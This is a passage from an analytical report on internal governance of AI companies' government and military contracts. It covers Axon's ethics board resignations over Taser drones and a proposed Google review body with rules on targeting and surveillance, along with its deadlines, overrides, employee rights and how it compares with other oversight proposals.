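Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It planned to install the drones in advance in schools and other likely targets, with cameras around them streaming live video. The board had never considered such a use. Members pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement, but it went ahead. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build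 Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them.

On 6 June nine of the board's 12 members resigned. Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, reported that Axon was halting the project after the resignations, and that its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the announcement had been meant to start a conversation. Al-Sibai reported that Axon dropped the plan first and the members resigned anyway because they had lost confidence in the company. Either way, public outcry and the threat of losing the board stopped the project within days, after a two-thirds vote had failed to stop it. Hirschman would have recognized the pattern, in which leaders ignore voice until exit becomes likely.

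None of the members depended on Axon for a living, so they could afford to resign. But they could do so only once, and afterwards they had no more access to the company's plans than the public did.

Axon later created a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and in 2023 it bought a company that makes drones for military and police use. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognize faces on a watch list, a test Axon called early research. The technology has improved since the board advised against it in 2019, and a company may reasonably revisit old advice, but the board's best-known achievement lasted only as long as Axon chose to keep it.

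### What could work for a deal due in weeks

Attaching the objection to the proposal is the quickest feature to copy. When State Department offices disagree, a proposal sent up for decision must include the dissenting office's memorandum. The NRC did much the same for its commissioners in March. This takes almost no extra time, because an executive who has to read a contract summary can read one more page. At both agencies, however, the objector normally helps prepare the proposal. An AI company would have to accept a memo from an engineer who has no part in the sale.

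A full review within weeks also looks feasible. The NRC's new target would sometimes fit into the 18 working days that Alex Turner had at Google, if the reviewers dropped their other work. Letting the submitter choose one panel member would add little delay if the company kept a list of people willing to serve. Agreeing on a summary of the objection could take a day, though the NRC allows ten.

An outside board like Axon's is harder to fit in, since its members have other jobs and may lack clearance for classified work. But a company can copy the idea of tying a vote to a specific use and holding a new vote if the use changes. Axon's board had rejected a limited police trial before the company announced drones in schools. A review of an AI contract could similarly become out of date if the customer asked for "any lawful use" in the last week of negotiations.

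The protections against retaliation are harder for a private company to adopt. An NRC employee who is punished for dissenting can go to an inspector general, an independent federal office that protects whistleblowers, or her union, and a diplomat can file a grievance over a bad evaluation. Their managers do not control the bodies that hear these complaints. A company can copy the wording of the rules, but unless it also gives staff an enforceable contract right or an outside arbitrator, the executives who wanted the deal will decide whether anyone has been punished for opposing it. Diplomats also change posts every few years, so a dissenter may soon have a new boss, while an AI researcher may have to keep the same one or resign.

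The NRC's panels depend on a shared mission as well. Everyone involved accepts that the agency exists to protect the public from radiation, so managers have to take it seriously when an engineer shows that a reactor is less safe than they thought. Executives and engineers at an AI company may agree on every fact about a military contract and still disagree about whether to sign it, so their disputes are more like those of diplomats. A diplomat whose dissent fails has to carry out the policy, find other work in the department or leave.

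## A proposed review body for government AI contracts

Alex Turner wrote his framework for government AI contracts on vacation days in March 2026. It proposes a Defense AI Review Body of seven senior employees who would check contracts against two written rules. They would review the riskiest contracts before the company signs them. Google never adopted the framework, so nobody knows how well it would work. But it specifies details that employee petitions for an ethics board usually leave open, such as how long reviewers may take and what an executive must do to overrule them. Turner later published a generic version of the 25-page text for any company that sells cloud services and AI.

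### Two rules and their limits

The first rule requires an identifiable person to make an independent judgement about each attack in which the company's AI helps to select and strike the target. Automatic defences against incoming missiles are exempt. The second rule forbids customers from using the company's AI on bulk data, including data from commercial brokers, to draw conclusions about people whom investigators have not already singled out for reasons specific to them.

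Written rules like these let employees report some policy objections as violations. An engineer who feared that the Pentagon would use Gemini to build files on ordinary Americans could report a breach of the second rule even if the practice was lawful. The rules are less useful to the engineer who thinks her company's model makes too many mistakes to be used near a weapon. She could argue that an officer can't make an independent judgement from unreliable output, since the reviewers are supposed to consider the quality of the information. But she would object even to a model that made no mistakes, and that objection would fail once the customer showed that a person was in control.

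The rules cover sales to any agency that can watch, detain or use force against people, from foreign armies to town police. They do not cover plain storage and computing power, so Unit 8200's use of Azure to store phone calls would not have been reviewed unless Microsoft was also supplying AI for the project. Google's sale of ordinary cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, which prompted Turner's campaign, would not have been reviewed either.

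### Members and recusal

The company's Chief Scientist would appoint the seven reviewers after consulting other executives. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that work with government customers. The seventh would come from outside AI engineering, and could be a lawyer who knows the law of war. Turner gave the government business two seats partly to make the proposal easier for Google's cloud division to accept. Those two members would have to recuse themselves from any contract that their own team or management chain had negotiated or was running. They could still vote on other contracts, but the other five members could outvote them.

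Members would serve two-year terms and spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews. At least four full-time staff, none of whom work in sales, would prepare the files.

Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances. They would read the classified details of a deal and tell the others, in unclassified terms, whether it seemed to comply and why. If the others did not trust the summary, a majority could send a second cleared person, possibly from outside the company, to check it. This might reduce the problem that clearances may have caused Microsoft in Israel. But the arrangement depends on Turner's view that an employee's unclassified opinion of a classified system belongs to the company. A government could dispute that and might prosecute the cleared member. The company would have to pay for an outside lawyer, and the member could stay silent if the lawyer confirmed a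 real legal risk.

### Two review tracks

Contracts that might involve targeting, surveillance, biometric identification or predictive policing would go through standard review before the company signed them. One of the AI researchers on the body would decide whether a contract needed standard review. For other work, such as translation or logistics, the company could sign immediately and the reviewers would look at the contract within 15 business days. If they found a problem, they would move the contract to standard review, but the company would already have signed it.

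A standard review would take up to ten business days from the day the reviewers confirmed that they had complete documents. They could extend it once, by up to ten more business days, by issuing a written hold. If they issued neither a hold nor an adverse finding in time, the company could go ahead, so an overworked body would approve contracts by default. Executives could not get default approvals by leaving seats empty, because new contracts on this track would have to wait whenever the body had fewer than four members.

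### Findings, overrides and notice

The reviewers would classify each contract as compliant, requiring modification or non-compliant, and list the documents they had read and the criteria they had applied. They would have two business days to report a finding of non-compliance to the Chief Scientist, who would have two more to approve the deal anyway or pass the finding to the chief executive. Only those two could override a finding, and whichever of them did would have to respond to the specific finding in writing. The reviewers could then vote to maintain their disagreement.

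The draft sets two conflicting deadlines for that written explanation. One clause bars the company from signing a contract until the explanation is written, while another gives executives 30 days to provide it after they decide to proceed. An executive who wanted to sign quickly would almost certainly rely on the second. A company that adopted the framework could fix this by adding a sentence saying that the 30 days do not apply to unsigned contracts.

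The members would send a finding to a committee of the company's board if six of the seven maintained it, or five if it concerned human control of force. The committee would not have to act. Turner included this step partly as a concession to offer in negotiations.

Once a year, all employees in the units that build or support the relevant AI would receive a report, including the number of overrides, whether the Chief Scientist or the chief executive made each one, and how often secrecy limited a review. The reviewers would count each agency separately, so leaders could not report an override on a contract serving six agencies as a single override. Employees would not see the findings or the executives' reasons.

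Leaders who wanted to close the body, cut its budget or move AI work outside its remit would have to give the same employees 30 days' notice. The notice would disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance, and the reviewers would keep their powers during the notice period. Google gave staff no such notice before it removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its AI Principles in 2025. The employees would have no vote, but 30 days is long enough to organize a petition.

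### What an employee could do

An employee in one of those units could report a suspected breach to the body's staff, anonymously or by name. The channel would be separate from the general compliance hotline and from managers who earn revenue from defence work. The employee would need only a good-faith concern, and the staff would have ten business days to assess it and recommend whether the reviewers should review it.

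The framework does not require anyone to tell the employee the result or to hear an appeal. This omission is surprising in such a detailed document, since many people stay silent because they expect no answer. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an objector receives a written decision with reasons and can usually appeal.

Employees assigned to a government deployment could ask for its compliance status. Within ten business days, they would learn whether the reviewers had found it compliant, were still reviewing it or had asked for changes. If leaders had overridden an adverse finding, the employees would learn which rule the deployment broke and whether the Chief Scientist or the chief executive had approved the deal. Their managers would not see the answer unless the employees shared it.

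An employee who learned of an override this way could refuse to keep working on the deployment without losing her job, and asking to move could not count against her in a performance review. This would probably worry executives more than the annual report, because they could lose engineers from a project within weeks. But the protection would cover only people assigned to the deployment. A researcher who trains Gemini but doesn't adapt it for the Pentagon might have no right to ask for the deployment's status. Employees would also have no right to leave the project if the reviewers had only asked for changes, even if the company was months late in making them.

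Retaliation would still be hard to prove and harder to punish. An employee who thought a manager had penalized her could tell the body's chair, who would record the complaint. If such complaints formed a pattern, the reviewers could declare that the company was obstructing their work. If the company did not stop within 15 days, they could tell all the AI staff, but none of these steps would give the employee her old job back.

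### If someone had filed a report on 1 April 2026

Suppose Google had adopted the framework before the Gemini negotiations, and an engineer had reported the planned Pentagon contract on Wednesday, 1 April, the day Turner sent his proposal to Hassabis. Suppose too that the reviewers had complete documents as soon as the staff finished their assessment. Counting weekdays, the latest dates would have been:

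| Step | Without the extension | With the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assess the report | 15 April | 15 April |
| Reviewers issue a finding | 29 April | 13 May |
| Finding reaches the Chief Scientist | 1 May | 15 May |
| Chief Scientist approves the deal or passes the finding to the chief executive | 5 May | 19 May |

The press reported the deal on Monday, 27 April. If the framework had set review deadlines but let Google sign in the meantime, the reviewers could have met every deadline and still finished two days late. Shorter deadlines would not have solved this. Cutting the staff's time from ten days to five would have made the finding due by 22 April, but the Chief Scientist could still have taken until 28 April to respond. Google could also have moved the signing forward.

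The hold before signature matters more because it makes the signing date depend on the review. Under the framework, Google could not have signed on 27 April while the review was still open. It would have had to wait for the finding and, if that was adverse, for an executive to start fixing the problem or explain the override. In the speed test, the hold increases *S*, the time until signature, whenever the review takes longer than expected.

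The hold also gives the sales team a reason to hand over documents promptly, because withholding them would delay its own deal. The review period starts only once the reviewers have everything they need, so without a hold, the team could keep back one annex and go on negotiating while the review waited. If the last annex had arrived on Friday, 24 April, the reviewers would have had until 8 May, and Google could not have signed before they finished.

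In principle, the Gemini contract should have been reviewed before signature without anyone reporting it, because its text mentions domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. An employee's report would be most useful if someone had described such a contract as office software and so put it on the other track. But the framework does not clearly state that a report pauses an unsigned contract while the staff assess it. If the Gemini contract had been on the wrong track and a report had not paused it, Google could still have signed on 27 April, and the routine check would not have been due until 18 May.

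The reviewers might also have needed much less than ten days. Turner's draft restricts AI for sensitive uses to systems that the company can monitor and switch off. Networks cut off from the company could run only narrow models, such as translation software, with their other abilities removed. If Turner is right that the Pentagon runs Gemini on servers with no connection to Google, the contract would have failed whatever the Pentagon planned to do with the model.

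### Overrides and one executive's appointments

Leaders who wanted the contract badly enough could still have signed it. Google went ahead in April despite a letter from about 600 employees, so having to list one more override in an annual report would probably not have stopped it. Axon announced its Taser drone even though its ethics board had voted against a much smaller trial.

But under the framework, a named person would have had to take responsibility for an override. If the review body had found against the Gemini contract, Jeff Dean would have had to either approve the deal himself, despite his 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, or send it to Sundar Pichai. Staff would at least have learned which of them had authorized it.

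A reviewer who resigned over how a finding was handled could also tell all the AI staff the general nature of the disagreement, without anyone's approval. This would give the reviewers some of the power that Axon's board members had when they resigned, though a Google employee who resigned would give up a salary.

Turner deliberately made the design depend on the Chief Scientist because he was already counting on Dean. He assumed only that the Chief Scientist would be reasonable long enough to appoint a good body. Fixed terms and notice rules were then supposed to protect it. They do so only partly, because the Chief Scientist could remove any member at any time by giving the other members a written explanation, which nobody would have to show to the rest of the staff.

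Google changed its Chief Scientist within four months of signing the contract. Dean left in August 2026 and Hassabis took over the post (Montti, 2026, *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away*). Under the draft framework, when a Chief Scientist leaves, the chair of the review body takes over their powers over it, including the power to appoint members. The draft does not provide for a successor to take those powers back. If it had been in force, they would have passed to a chair Dean had chosen, and Hassabis could have become Chief Scientist without gaining control of the reviewers.

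That would protect the body from a hostile successor, but it would also let the chair lead the review of a contract and then decide, in the Chief Scientist's place, whether to accept the result. The chief executive could still override the finding, but few companies would permanently deny a new executive a power that came with the job.

### Confidential findings

A company lawyer would attend all the body's deliberations, without a vote, so that the company could treat the findings and internal messages as legally privileged. Turner presented this to Google as an advantage, because plaintiffs normally cannot demand privileged material in a lawsuit. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a defence contractor, over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. No court has yet held an AI supplier liable on a similar theory, but an executive could reasonably worry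 that their company would be the first. Turner argued that a record of careful reviews would help the company defend itself, and that the company could choose when to reveal it.

The protection may be weaker than he hoped. American courts do not usually treat a business discussion as privileged just because a lawyer was in the room. A company that shows a court the favourable parts of a privileged record may also have to hand over related parts it would rather withhold.

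Privilege has a drawback for employees too. They could count the overrides but not judge whether the reviewers had been right, and an outside assessor could not check the findings without the company's permission. There is still a reasonable case for privilege, because reviewers who expected a plaintiff's lawyer to read their drafts would write vaguely, and executives would have another reason to reject the review body altogether. A company could reduce the drawback by giving staff a short, separate statement of which rule a contract broke and why leaders went ahead, leaving out the legal advice.

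### When the customer refuses

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and he wanted Google to walk away if it did. Some of the terms would be hard for any army to accept. If a contract allowed "all lawful use", reviewers with security clearances would be entitled to read the government's legal analysis of the planned uses, and a neutral third party would check compliance. The company would also have to be able to suspend its AI within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. The Chief Scientist and chief executive would decide whether to suspend it during a military operation, and could choose a narrower restriction if a full suspension would endanger people. A Pentagon official who already worried that Anthropic might alter Claude would probably see this as a threat.

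The framework binds only the company, so even a willing customer would have to agree to the terms in the contract. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that much of the reporting on the Pentagon's AI deals suggests they are "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules. In that case, the limits on use are whatever the two sides negotiate. Without knowing the type of contract, outsiders can't tell whether a company could enforce its red lines. Under ordinary federal contracts, with limited exceptions, a supplier can't terminate even if the government breaks the terms.

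Monitoring could cause a separate dispute over usage records, which Turner's reviewers would need to detect forbidden targeting or profiling. According to Lawfare's analysis, a draft US government contract clause counts logs and other information generated by government use as government data. The clause exempts purely technical data, but does not define the boundary between that and information about what the government is doing. Under such a clause, the company might keep its monitoring tools but lose access to the records it needed.

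### Boards and personal trust

Hassabis raises a more basic objection, that governance boards fail when the pressure is greatest. He came to this view after years of trying to get one. An independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. According to Andreas Kirsch, who worked at DeepMind when he wrote about it, the board met once, informally, in 2015 and was then effectively abandoned. When an interviewer later asked Hassabis whether the board existed, he replied that it was "all confidential".

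Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also tried to take DeepMind out of Google. They got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to release the lab, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on a book by Sebastian Mallaby. After Pichai refused even a semi-independent board, Hassabis worked to build trust with Google's leaders instead. He said that "safety isn't about governance structures."

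The failed bid for independence is weak evidence that boards don't work, because Google never allowed the proposed board to be created. It shows how hard it is to get a parent company to give up control, even with a billion dollars and three years of negotiation. The ethics board that met once is better evidence for Hassabis's view, as is OpenAI's experience in November 2023. OpenAI's board used its full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

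Turner replies that an executive with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, and that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Pichai had refused him a board. Turner thinks a good structure reduces how much people need to trust anyone.

Reviewers under the framework would only have to record that a deal broke a rule, not stop it, and the design assumes that leaders may then ignore them. This answers much of Hassabis's objection, but employees would still have to sign a finding that their chief executive did not want, perhaps in the last week of a large negotiation. The drone swarm review did not test whether employees would do this, since Google had little to lose by withdrawing.

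Hassabis himself has since proposed a board, though not for Google. In July 2026 he called for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that most of its board would be independent. AI companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but models could later have to pass the body's tests before being sold in the United States. He may well think an outside board with legal backing can resist pressure that a company's internal board could not. But the proposed body would test models for dangerous abilities, and nothing in the reported plan would let it review a contract with an army.

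Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment research for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, takes a position between Turner's and Hassabis's. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that people working on AI safety should stop seeking commitments from companies and build expert oversight instead. He was discussing AI safety in general, before the Pentagon dispute. If his argument applies to contracts, it favours Turner's permanent staff and trained reviewers and casts doubt on how long the two written rules would last.

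### Other proposals for AI companies

DeepMind's London staff asked for a body independent of the company, which Turner's is not. Their May 2026 letter seeking union recognition also asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, Fortune reported. That right is much broader than the one Turner proposes, because an employee could use it without waiting for a review or an override, and could object to a contract that broke no rule. A company would find it harder to plan around, because it could not know in advance how many people would refuse. Under Turner's proposal, however, an employee with a serious moral objection would have to keep working if the reviewers found the contract compliant.

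The union route might also produce an agreement that executives could not withdraw on their own, whereas they could dissolve Turner's body after 30 days' notice. On 19 May DeepMind rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to continue discussions through Acas, Britain's workplace conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. The demands reported so far do not specify who would sit on the ethics body, how quickly it would work or whether it could stop a sale.

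The OpenAI employees who wanted independent lawyers to read the Pentagon contract made a smaller request. A law firm could probably do that in days, and staff would learn what the wording allowed, which they would not learn from Turner's confidential findings. But lawyers hired for one contract could not delay it and would have no reason to review later ones.

Under the 2026 proposal for embedded outside assessors, an unresolved dispute could go to an independent or government body, whereas Turner's chain of escalation ends with the company's own board. For a Pentagon contract, a government body might have to overrule another part of the administration, so an independent body outside government would be the more useful addition.
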